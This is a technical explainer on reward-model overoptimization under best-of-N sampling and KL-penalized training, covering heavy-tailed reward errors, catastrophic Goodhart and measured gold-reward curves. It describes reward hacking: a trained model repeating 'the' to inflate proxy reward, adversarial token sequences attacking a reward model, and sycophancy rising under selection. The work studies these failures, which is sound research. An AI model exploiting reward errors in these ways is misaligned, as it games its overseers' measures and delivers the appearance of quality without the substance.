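P(N) = 0.995^N − 0.495^N

The first term is the probability that none of the N draws is an outlier. The second is the probability that all N draws come from the bottom group.

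| N | Prevalence of the behavior | Share of returned responses that are outliers | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5% | 0 |
| 7 | 96% | 3.4% | 0.66 |
| 50 | 78% | 22% | 1.2 |
| 138 | 50% | 50% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 5.2 |

By the seventh draw, the bottom group has almost no chance of winning, so the main effect of further draws is to make an outlier more likely. Prevalence therefore peaks at N = 7 and returns to its baseline near N = 138. The opening example, in which a developer drew seven answers and then 1,000, is the same case with the labels swapped.

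The rarity of the outliers affects the baseline crossing much more than the peak. If the outliers are ten times rarer, the peak only moves from N = 7 to N = 10, but the crossing moves from N = 138 to nearly 1,400. Prevalence peaks once the draws are unlikely to all come from the bottom group, which takes few draws in either case. It returns to the baseline when there is a 50% chance that the draws include an outlier, which takes a number of draws inversely proportional to the outliers' share.

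When tilting is used with the same reward, the behavior's share peaks at only 71%. Best-of-N can't multiply the probability of any response by more than N, so at N = 7 the outliers' share is at most 3.5%. The share of responses that score 0 falls from 49.5% to 0.7%, because best-of-N discards them whenever the sample contains a higher score, whether that score is 1 or 100. Tilting would need β ≈ 4.9 to make them equally rare relative to responses with the behavior, and this would also multiply the odds of an outlier against a response with the behavior by about 17,000.

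The outliers' exact score is irrelevant to best-of-N as long as it is above 1, but it makes a great difference to tilting:

| Outliers' score | Peak under tilting | β at the peak | β at the baseline crossing | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 99% | 11.5 | 4,605 | peak of 96% at N = 7, crossing near 138 |
| 1.5 | 92% | 3.5 | 9.2 | same |
| 3 | 71% | 1.30 | 2.25 | same |
| 10 | 54% | 0.24 | 0.39 | same |

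There is no general way to convert N in best-of-N to β in tilting so that the turning point of one method predicts the turning point of the other. Matching the methods by KL divergence doesn't work either. With outliers at 3, tilting peaks at a KL divergence of 0.35 nats and best-of-N at 0.66, and the peaks differ in height by 25 percentage points.

The cap of N also delays the second reversal in the previous section, where one in a million of the responses with the behavior scores 5. Under best-of-N, the behavior's prevalence falls to about 0.1% near N = 1,800 and doesn't return to 50% until N is almost 1.4 million.

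### Four courses and a claim about turning points

Khalaf and colleagues predict which of their four courses true quality will take from whether the rank curve slopes up or down at its two ends:

| Slope of Q at the lowest rewards | Slope of Q at the highest rewards | Predicted course |
|---|---|---|
| up | up | steady gain |
| up | down | gain, then loss |
| down | up | loss, then gain |
| down | down | steady loss |

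The slope of the rank curve at the top determines whether prevalence rises or falls at very large N. The slope at the bottom is a poor guide to how prevalence first changes, because all quantiles have equal weight at N = 1. For example, we can smooth the rank curve of the behavior found between the 10th and 60th percentiles so that it slopes up at the bottom and down at the top. The table then predicts that prevalence will rise before it falls, but it still falls from the first extra draw.

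The table has only four rows because Khalaf and colleagues also state that true quality has at most one turning point, assuming only that the true reward is bounded. Shape transfer allows two turning points when the rank curve Q has two, so such a curve is the natural place to look for a counterexample to their claim.

Suppose the share of correct answers is 25% in the bottom half of the ranking, 75% from there to quantile 0.95, 25% from there to quantile 0.999, and 75% in the top thousandth. Then

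P(N) = 0.75 − 0.5 × (0.5^N − 0.95^N + 0.999^N)

| N | 1 | 4 | 17 | 78 | 600 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 48% | 63% | 47% | 30% | 48% | 73% |

Accuracy rises until N = 4, falls until N = 78, and then climbs toward 75%. It turns twice and crosses the baseline twice, so the claim is false as stated. Replacing the sharp steps with steep slopes barely changes the numbers, so the steps don't cause the reversals. If we also give the flat stretches a slight upward slope, Q slopes up at both ends. According to the table, accuracy should then rise steadily, but it still falls by half between N = 4 and N = 78.

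The error is in how the proof uses total positivity. The slope of P(N) is the average, over winning responses, of Q(u) × (1/N + log u). For any given N, the second factor is negative at low u and positive at high u, so the product changes sign once. The proof then cites a theorem that the average of such a function under totally positive weights changes sign at most once as N increases. But the theorem requires a function that does not depend on N, and this product contains the term 1/N.

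The cited theorem preserves the order of signs, so if it applied here, the slope of P(N) could only go from negative to positive. That would rule out a gain followed by a loss, which is the pattern the proof was meant to explain.

The claim becomes true if we also assume that Q itself turns at most once. The synthetic experiment of Khalaf and colleagues satisfies this condition by construction, because the proxy equals the true reward up to a cutoff, and above the cutoff the true reward falls as the proxy rises. For a real reward model, the condition has to be tested empirically, and whether it holds depends on the model's errors, especially among its highest scores.

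The condition also matters for choosing N. Gui and colleagues show that if Q rises and then falls, one can stop at the first N where another draw no longer helps, knowing that no larger N does better. In the two-turn example, this rule stops at N = 4 with 63% accuracy, although accuracy eventually exceeds 70%. A method that searches for any N where the slope is zero, as Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune does, could return N = 78, the worst choice. One couldn't predict the later recovery from the results up to N = 78. Dorner et al. likewise conclude that one generally can't predict accuracy with many samples from accuracy with few.

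## How the tails of the reward distribution decide the long-run direction

As N grows, prevalence under best-of-N approaches the value of the rank curve at the very top of the ranking. That value depends on why some responses get extreme scores. A response that outscores a million others might be exceptionally good, or the reward model might have made an exceptionally large error in its favor.

To compare these explanations, Gui and colleagues write

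score = true quality + error

and assume that quality lies in a fixed range and that the error is independent of it. If no answer can be worth more than 1 point, a score of 10 must be mostly error, whether the answer is good or bad. The score can still be evidence of quality, because a good answer needs a slightly smaller error to reach it. The strength of that evidence depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

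### Normal, exponential and power-law errors

Suppose quality is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is quality plus error, and half of all base responses are correct. A correct answer then scores 10 if its error is 9, and a wrong answer scores 10 if its error is 10. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer scoring 10 is correct are the error's density at 9 divided by its density at 10. The table shows the share of correct answers at each score for three error distributions, all with scale 1. The Laplace distribution falls off exponentially on both sides. The Student-t distribution, here with three degrees of freedom, has power-law tails.

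| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student-t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

With normal errors, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times less likely than an error of 9, and this ratio grows with the size of the error, so higher scores are increasingly strong evidence of quality. With Laplace errors, each extra point makes an error 2.7 times less likely, whatever its size, so all scores above 1 are equally strong evidence. With Student-t errors, an error of 100 is only 4% less likely than an error of 99. A score of 100 is therefore almost no evidence of quality, and the share of correct answers among those with that score is close to the base rate.

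These cases differ in λ, the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls far out in the tail. It is the number of nats of likelihood lost when an already huge error grows by one more point. λ is infinite for normal errors, 1/b for Laplace errors with scale b, and zero for Student-t, Pareto and log-normal errors. Gui and colleagues prove that the average quality of the top-ranked responses approaches the average under the base distribution of quality reweighted by exp(λ × quality). Only the best quality remains if λ is infinite, average quality returns to the base average if λ is zero, and any value in between gives a plateau, which is e/(1 + e) ≈ 73% in the example.

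These are the weights of a tilted policy with true quality as the reward and β = λ. When error and quality are independent, exp(β × score) splits into exp(β × quality) times exp(β × error), and the second factor cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. At any β, the tilted policy therefore has the same average quality as if the reward had no error. This holds as long as the average of exp(β × error) is finite, which is true at every β for normal errors, only below 1/b for Laplace errors, and at no positive β for errors with heavier tails. The long-run quality under best-of-N is the quality that tilting approaches as β rises toward the largest value for which the tilted policy exists.

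Independent errors can make average quality fall as optimization pressure increases under best-of-N, but not under an exact tilted policy. Gui and colleagues show exactly when this fall is possible under best-of-N. If the logarithm of the error's density is concave, as it is for normal and Laplace errors, average quality never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of quality. Otherwise, there is some pair of quality levels for which average quality falls over some range of scores.

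### How late the turn can come

In the Student-t example, the share of correct answers peaks at N = 11, then falls to about 66% at N = 100, 58% at N = 1,000 and 51% at N = 1,000,000. The largest of a thousand such errors is typically around 10 and the largest of a million around 100, so the shares at those two values of N are close to the last two rows of the table. With normal errors, increasing N keeps helping, but more and more slowly. The largest of a thousand normal errors averages 3.2, and the largest of a million only 4.9.

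A Student-t distribution with many degrees of freedom looks normal except far from its center. Its log-density gets steeper until the error reaches √ν scale units, where ν is the number of degrees of freedom, and then flattens. Gui and colleagues use this to derive a rule of thumb for the turning point N. When errors are large compared with the range of quality, N is near 1/p, where p is the probability of an error above √ν scale units. For three degrees of freedom, the rule gives N = 11, the same as exact calculations for correct and wrong answers. For five, it gives 26, while the exact calculations give 22 to 24. For 30, it gives about 330,000.

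Gui and colleagues mapped these patterns in simulations with N up to 512. They drew quality from a uniform distribution, added several kinds of error, and scaled the errors to produce six correlations between score and quality, from 0.5 to 0.95. They simulated 20,000 sets of candidates for each combination and counted a downturn only if the drop from the peak to N = 512 was statistically clear.

| Error | Average quality up to N = 512 | Eventual average quality in theory |
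|---|---|---|
| Normal | rises at all six correlations | best possible |
| Laplace | no downturn, mostly a plateau | between the base average and the best |
| Student-t, 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom | downturn at all six correlations | base average |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | borderline | base average |
| Student-t, 30 degrees of freedom | rises at all six correlations | base average |

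In the simulations with 30 degrees of freedom, the curve rises throughout the tested range but must eventually fall. For large N, the advantage over the base average shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−1/ν), where ν is the degrees of freedom. At N = 512, this factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but still 0.81 for ν = 30.

A more accurate score delays the reversal and makes it smaller. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and reduced the later drop from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality. With six degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the peak came at N = 128 and the drop was only 0.02. But greater accuracy doesn't change λ, so it can't prevent quality from eventually returning to the base average. Having few heavy-tailed errors doesn't help much either, because even a tiny share of them, mixed with normal errors,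 makes λ zero. Halving that share only about doubles the N at which the damage appears.

If quality has no upper limit, the long-run direction depends on how its tail compares with the error's. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, simulated this case with N up to 65,536, giving quality twice the standard deviation of the error in most runs. With normal errors, average quality rose throughout. With log-normal or Student-t errors, it peaked and then declined in all six combinations they tried. In five of them, the decline began somewhere around N = 100 to 1,000. With errors from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that the variance is infinite, selection never improved quality noticeably.

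### When poor responses have noisier scores

When errors are independent of quality, best-of-N can lose everything it gained, but average quality doesn't end up below the base average. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimizing a measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which applies. In the model of Gui and colleagues, harm is possible even without a heavy tail when the size of the errors depends on quality.

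Suppose half of all base responses are good, with normally distributed scores that have mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The other half are poor, and their scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. A good response outscores a poor one 71% of the time, so a little selection helps. But poor responses outnumber good ones at scores above 3.5, a range that includes about one response in 125. About one response in 4,300 scores above 5, and only 7% of those are good.

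The logarithm of a normal density explains why. For a response of quality r whose errors have standard deviation σ, it is

−(s − r)²/(2σ²) − log σ + constant = −s²/(2σ²) + s × r/σ² + terms that don't grow with s

At high scores s, the s² term, which depends only on the spread, outweighs the term containing quality, which grows only in proportion to s. Gui and colleagues call this "scale beats shift" and prove that, as N grows, average quality under best-of-N converges to the quality level with the noisiest scores. If that is the worst level, selection eventually returns almost only the worst responses.

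They also simulated this with uniformly distributed quality and N up to 512. When errors were largest for good responses, average quality was highest at N = 512 for all six correlations. When errors were largest for poor responses, average quality rose and then fell at the four lower correlations, with peaks at N = 4, 6, 12 and 32. The largest drop was 1.94 standard deviations of quality. The best possible response was 1.73 standard deviations above average, so a drop that large must have left selection worse than choosing at random. One of the scorers at these four correlations still ranked the better of two responses first 83% of the time.

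Errors that grow as quality moves away from zero in either direction needn't cause this. Gui and colleagues tested errors proportional to the absolute value of quality, so the best and worst responses had equally noisy scores. The s² terms are then equal for the best and worst responses, so the difference in quality determines which are favored, and average quality kept rising in the test.

Dependence between the true goal and the discrepancy can also change how the heaviness of the discrepancy's tail matters. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyzes a case in which the largest discrepancies tend to occur where the true goal is lowest. Optimization then drives the goal toward zero, and does so faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail. A measurement of the tail is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which responses have the largest discrepancies.

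### Which behavior takes over

For any yes/no behavior, good or bad, the odds that a response with score s shows it are the base odds multiplied by the ratio of the score densities at s for responses with and without the behavior. For large N, only that ratio at very high scores matters. Gui and colleagues rank the heaviest tail first in importance, then the largest spread, then the mean.

How completely one group takes over depends on the shape of the tails. The following limits for best-of-N come from the density ratios.

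| Upper tails of both groups | Same spread, means differ by d | Different spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | the group with the higher mean takes over | the wider group takes over |
| Exponential with scale b | its odds grow by a factor of exp(d/b), then level off | the wider group takes over |
| Power law, share above s proportional to s^(−ν) | prevalence returns to the base rate | the wider group's odds grow by a factor of (ratio of spreads)^ν, then level off |

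For example, if both groups follow a power law with ν = 3 and the responses with the behavior have twice the spread, the odds of the behavior end up eight times as high. Prevalence then rises from a base rate of 50% to 89% and stays there. If the two groups have different values of ν, the share of responses from the group with the smaller value approaches 100%.

The long-run direction may appear only at an N too large to use in practice. Suppose corrections of a user's false belief score 0 on average and responses that agree with it score 1, with both sets of scores normally distributed. The standard deviation is 1.2 for corrections and 1 for agreeing responses. Because their scores vary more, corrections eventually become the majority of selected responses, even though labelers favor agreement on average. But if half of all responses are corrections, they become the majority only above a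 score of 6.2, which about one response in ten million exceeds. A developer who draws a thousand responses would see only the increase in sycophancy. If the standard deviation for corrections were 1.5, as in the example of noisier scores for poor responses, the switch would come at a score that about one response in 125 exceeds.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Heavy tails can do more damage in training with a KL penalty than in best-of-N, because best-of-N can't multiply any response's probability by more than N, while a KL penalty sets no such cap. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if large values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential distribution. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, then no matter how high a target for average reward and how small a KL budget we choose, some policy meets both.

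The proof constructs the policy by choosing a high threshold t and raising the total probability of responses that score above t to about c/t, without changing their relative probabilities. Average reward rises by at least about c, because these responses all score more than t. The table shows the gain and the KL divergence for c = 1. The share of base responses that score above t is t⁻³ in the power-law column and e^(−t) in the exponential column.

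| Threshold t | Power law: reward gain | Power law: KL (nats) | Exponential: reward gain | Exponential: KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.34 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1.49 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 1.50 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Making a rare response common requires a KL divergence from the original policy equal to the logarithm of how rare the response was. If the reward distribution has a power-law tail, the divergence needed to reach reward t grows like log t, so the most extreme responses give the most reward per unit of divergence. With an exponential tail, the divergence grows in proportion to t, so extreme responses have no such advantage.

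The policy in the last row gives ordinary responses 99.99% of the time. Its average quality is close to the base average unless quality has a heavy tail, because the average of a light-tailed quantity can't change much when the KL divergence is tiny. Kwa and colleagues call high reward with no gain in quality *catastrophic Goodhart*. The result holds even if error and quality aren't independent, but it requires that the reward depend only on the finished text and that each chosen token be simply appended to the text so far. Both conditions usually hold when developers train language models on a reward model.

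The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not whether training finds them. Kwa and colleagues note that these are only one family of high-scoring policies. If training maximizes reward minus a fixed multiple of the KL divergence, they expect both reward and KL divergence to grow, so quality could improve too. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL budget. Once the average reward is large, making rare exploits more extreme raises it while adding little KL divergence, and the policy can stay within the budget by giving up quality elsewhere.

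A more reassuring theorem states that when errors are light-tailed and independent, quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. The proof needs finite exponential moments at every β. But the theorem's definition of light-tailed also admits exponential tails, for which no optimal policy exists once β is too large, so the theorem holds in somewhat fewer cases than it claims.

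The independent case also shows that catastrophic Goodhart is different from a reversal. Suppose errors are heavy-tailed but independent of quality, and have a distant upper limit so that the tilted policy exists at every β. Average quality never falls as β grows, but even a small β produces a large KL divergence, almost all of it from making large errors more common. Quality would therefore look nearly flat over a wide range of KL divergence. Quality can fall under an exact tilt only if it is related to the errors.

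In actual training, the two are usually related. Kwa and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters and treated a reward model's score as true quality. The proxy reward was this score plus an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often "the" appeared. They adjusted the penalty automatically, aiming for a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more "the"s than usual. Later, it produced long runs of the word, and the proxy reward passed one billion. They note that clipping the reward would have prevented this.

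Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a small proxy reward model and used a stronger reward model for the gold reward. In some runs, they first raised the size of each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign, which makes the tails much heavier but leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. Best-of-N would therefore have picked the same responses with or without the stretching. With a KL penalty and the stretched scores, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the base model, while the gold reward rose and then collapsed. When they replaced the KL penalty with one that more severely penalizes large increases in any response's probability, the gold reward mostly levelled off instead.

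### Skew, outlier clusters and bounded rewards

Skew in the reward distribution can reverse the trend in a behavior's prevalence at moderate optimization pressure, but it doesn't determine where prevalence ends up. A skewed distribution whose plot shows a long upper tail may have a light tail, a heavy tail or an upper limit, and these have different long-run effects.

An *outlier cluster* is a small group of responses with similar, very high scores, like the 1% that score 3 in the earlier outlier example. Once N is large enough that nearly every returned response comes from the cluster, the effect of increasing N further depends on how the responses within it differ. Suppose a flaw in the reward model adds 10 points to a random 1% of responses, on top of its usual normally distributed errors. As N grows, average quality rises, falls and then rises again. At N = 100, there is a 63% chance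 that the sample includes at least one response with the bonus. If it includes exactly one, that response wins whatever its quality, so average quality falls back toward the base average. At N = 10,000, the sample includes about 100 of them, all with the same bonus, so the winner is about as good as in best-of-100 without the flaw.

With a true *heavy tail*, there is no such recovery, because a larger sample always turns up still larger errors.

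A language model can produce only finitely many responses of limited length, so its reward always has a maximum and is never strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it can become large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its actual range. The theory then applies until selection or training gets close to the maximum.

A low upper limit on the reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, because no response can score high enough for a tiny KL divergence to raise the average reward much, but it doesn't rule out reversals. In the outlier example, no score was above 3, and prevalence still reversed. Passing the score through an S-shaped function keeps the ranking, so it affects training but not best-of-N. Clipping does affect best-of-N, because all scores above the cutoff become ties. In the example with Student-t errors, clipping at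 2.3 would tie the top 10% of responses, and the share of correct answers would settle at 73% for large N rather than fall back to 50%. The drawback is that clipping also hides real differences above the cutoff. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses if its profits were clipped.

### The tails of actual reward models

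Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling, with 7 billion parameters, and a smaller one with 1.4 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts generated by a chat model looked approximately normal, as did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with a tail somewhat heavier than normal. However, random tokens are a less realistic base policy than a chat model.

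Sampling can't reach the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best sequence they found scored less than 3 points above the chat model's average, and the chat model's probability of producing it was about e^(−1340). Using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence from the chat model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is the opposite of the power-law example, where a small divergence gives a large increase in reward. The search covered a tiny part of the space of possible texts, so a stronger method might still find a heavy tail.

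Later work mostly agrees. Zhang and colleagues describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts, which is why they had to stretch the scores. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated the tails of a reward model's scores for 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses each, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. But they rescaled rewards to run from 0 to 1, and by "heavy" they mean that many responses score near the maximum, so a reward can be heavy-tailed in their sense without any of the extreme scores that lead to catastrophic Goodhart. Their results do show that the upper end of the distribution varies a lot between prompts.

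The scale of the scores can also distort estimates of the tail. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) scored the outputs of four language models with a toxicity classifier that returns probabilities. The standard tail index, which is positive for power laws and about zero for exponential or normal tails, was between 0.9 and 1.2. This suggests extremely heavy tails, but after Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, the index was between −0.18 and 0. Small samples were also misleading. A difference of 0.28 between two conditions in a pilot with 2,000 prompts shrank to 0.009 with 30,000. These were toxicity scores, but the same problems would affect a reward model's scores.

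Rewards with light tails in ordinary samples may develop heavier tails once a policy is optimized to exploit the reward model. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model with raw token sequences, many of which read as nonsense. With a KL penalty, the rewards developed a much heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a second reward model's scores rose and then fell. The setup was artificial, since the reward model never saw the prompts, but it shows that optimization can produce extreme scores that are missing from ordinary samples.

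If reward models have light tails, the rise and fall of true quality under optimization needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the cause is that error depends on quality, with the largest errors tending to occur in bad responses. In their example, errors are normal, average zero at every quality level, and occur only when quality is between −1 and 1. Quality is also normal and has no upper limit, but it approaches a finite value as selection for higher scores gets stronger. They give this value as 0, but it is 1, because among equally noisy responses, better ones still reach a high score more easily. Unbiased, light-tailed errors are therefore not enough to make strong optimization safe.

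The reward model's accuracy among its highest-scoring responses therefore matters more than the overall shape of its scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning in *Chasing the Tail*. They trace over-optimization to rewards that don't reliably separate excellent responses from merely great ones, and they reduced it substantially by scoring responses against written rubrics designed to make that distinction.

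## Measured curves of answer quality

In experiments with real reward models, gold reward has often risen and then fallen as optimization pressure grew, but accuracy on problems whose answers a program can check has rarely fallen noticeably.

### The gold-model experiments

The best-known curves come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough labels from people would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the judge. A 1.2-billion-parameter language model wrote pairs of responses. The researchers always labeled the response with the higher gold score as the better one, so the labels contained no noise. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized against each proxy with either best-of-N or PPO,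 a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and tracked the gold score. They mostly ran PPO without a KL penalty.

With both methods, gold reward rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. The gain in gold reward over the base policy closely followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-N
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are fitted constants. (This β is unrelated to the β that sets the pressure in KL-penalized training.) The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is α − 2βd. For reinforcement learning, it is α − β − β log d, because the derivative of d log d is log d + 1.

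| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × exp(α/β − 1) |
| d at the baseline crossing | α/β | exp(α/β) |
| KL at the crossing, relative to the peak | 4 times | e² ≈ 7.4 times |

If gold reward under best-of-N peaks at N = 100, where the KL divergence is 3.6 nats, then under the formula it falls back to the base policy's level at 14.5 nats, or N of about 5 million. A developer who draws too many responses would therefore usually lose only part of the gain over the base policy.

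With a positive β, both formulas must peak and then fall, and neither can describe a plateau, so a good fit to a rising curve is no evidence that the curve will fall. But Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data only up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They are less confident about the reinforcement learning formula near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

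β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, and larger proxies reached higher peaks. More training comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The formula for reinforcement learning also suggests a benefit from collecting new comparisons during training. Suppose training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh proxy for each, and α and β stay the same. The total gain is then

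k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

so the peak is k times as far out and k times as high. This is an extrapolation that Gao and colleagues didn't test, and they expect it to fail when k is large.

Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy reward model can't make gold reward fall, so "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes most of the decline to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, for which its scores are less reliable. The experiments don't measure the gold model's own errors, so the curves don't show where people would have noticed a decline.

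### Why KL divergence can't compare methods

Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-N to improve gold reward, and gold reward also started to fall at a far larger divergence. Under best-of-N, the divergence grows roughly like log N. In PPO without a KL penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

KL divergence counts every change in the policy, whether or not the change affects reward. Training might alter a model's punctuation, which would add divergence without improving either the proxy or the gold reward. A well-aimed change can also alter behavior a lot while adding little divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between methods. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

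The KL values recorded during training can also be hard to interpret. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a GRPO run on legal questions in which accuracy fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, while the recorded KL divergence rose only from 0.0009 to 0.007 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any outcome can differ between two models by at most √(KL/2). That is 2 percentage points at step 15 and 6 at step 45, so accuracy could have changed by at most 8 points between those steps, but it fell by 17. Some of the drop may be chance, since the test had only 84 questions, but accuracy fell by 43 points over the full run on a set of 320. The recorded value is probably an average per token, as is common in GRPO software, so the divergence for a whole response could be hundreds of times larger.

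Direct preference training, which fits a language model to preference comparisons without a separate reward model, produces the same rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. The win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, and the smallest models began to decline almost immediately. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, and a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-N formula, fitted them about equally well.

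### Small proxies and noisy labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. The proxies predicted 60–75% of held-out preferences correctly.

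One study tested best-of-N up to N = 12,500 and found that combining several proxies could prevent the decline. Gold reward no longer fell when each response was ranked by the lowest score from five copies of a proxy trained with different random seeds. Averaging the five scores wasn't enough when the labels were noisy. Much of the decline probably came from errors that differed between copies, since neither method would have removed an error shared by all five.

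Khalaf and colleagues reused responses from this work, 12,600 for each prompt. They trained 32 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 comparisons, with and without 25% label noise, using four random seeds for each combination. They then used the proxies to score the responses to 800 prompts.

Gold reward took at least three different courses:

- It rose and then fell in some runs, including runs without label noise on 10,000 and 20,000 comparisons. This pattern was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data.
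- It fell from the start in others.
- In some runs with noisy labels, on 20,000 and 80,000 comparisons, it fell or stayed flat over low and middling N and then rose at high N.

Khalaf and colleagues give no count for each course, so the experiment shows that these patterns occur but not how often.

The immediate declines are odd because they require a proxy that ranks responses worse than chance. A proxy trained on the gold model's preferences should do better than that, even with a quarter of those preferences reversed. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a large training set may make a proxy's errors appear at smaller N. But Gao and colleagues found that more data improved gold reward, and with such small proxies and only four seeds, chance differences in training seem at least as plausible an explanation.

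The late rises are also uncertain, because when N is close to the pool size, the estimate depends almost entirely on the single top-scoring response to each prompt.

### Accuracy on checkable problems

Gui and colleagues looked for declines in a public collection with 32 responses to each prompt. Four language models wrote the responses, and the prompts came from five tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, a broad multiple-choice exam, Python programming, and following precise instructions. Thirteen reward models scored the responses, giving 65 pairs of task and reward model.

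They first checked whether the four highest-scoring responses to a prompt were correct less often, on average, than all 32 responses. This was true for six of the 65 pairs, all in programming.

| Reward model | Correct program ranked above a wrong one | Best N | Accuracy lost from best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
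| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |

Only Eurus met the strict test for a rise followed by a fall. With Nemotron, InternLM2-7B and Starling, accuracy began falling at the second draw. The evidence for the other two reward models was weaker. Accuracy rose at the second draw only for the two reward models that ranked correct programs above wrong ones more than half the time, as the theory predicts for a single prompt.

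Whether failures occur only in programming depends slightly on the cutoff. If the check uses the top two responses instead of the top four, one pair from the science questions also fails. If it uses the top eight, Eurus passes by a small margin.

The highest-scoring wrong programs were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to run without syntax errors, define the requested function and include documentation. They were less likely to include examples or tests. These are only correlations, but a reward model that scores code by its appearance would produce this pattern.

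The same reward model could also do well or badly depending on which language model wrote the code. The four programs Eurus ranked highest were correct 13 points more often than average when Llama-3-8B wrote them, but 13 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did. A range of N that is safe for a reward model with one language model may therefore not be safe with another.

Gui and colleagues also built a larger pool, with 256 answers from a 7-billion-parameter model to each of 500 competition problems (the MATH-500 set) and 1,319 grade-school problems. They tested four reward models on both sets. When the reward models saw the question and the answer, seven of the eight curves peaked before N = 256, but they then fell by at most 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from a plateau.

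They then hid the question. For one reward model, Tulu-3 8B, this moved the peak on MATH-500 from N = 64 to N = 4, and accuracy fell by 6 points after the peak. It would be natural to conclude that a reward model without the question can't recognize a wrong answer, but two further tests make this doubtful:

| What Tulu-3 8B saw | Correct answer ranked above a wrong one | Peak N | Accuracy lost by N = 256 |
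|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | 64 | 0.5 points |
| Answer only | 58% | 4 | 6.0 points |
| Placeholder text, then the answer | 70% | 96 | 0.8 points |
| A different problem's question, then the answer | 61% | 16 | 1.0 points |

Only the 6-point loss is statistically clear. Gui and colleagues presented the answer as the user's message in that test and as the assistant's reply in the others. The unfamiliar format may have contributed more to the loss than the missing question did. Hiding the question also produced no clear decline for the other three reward models on MATH-500, or for any of the four on the grade-school problems.

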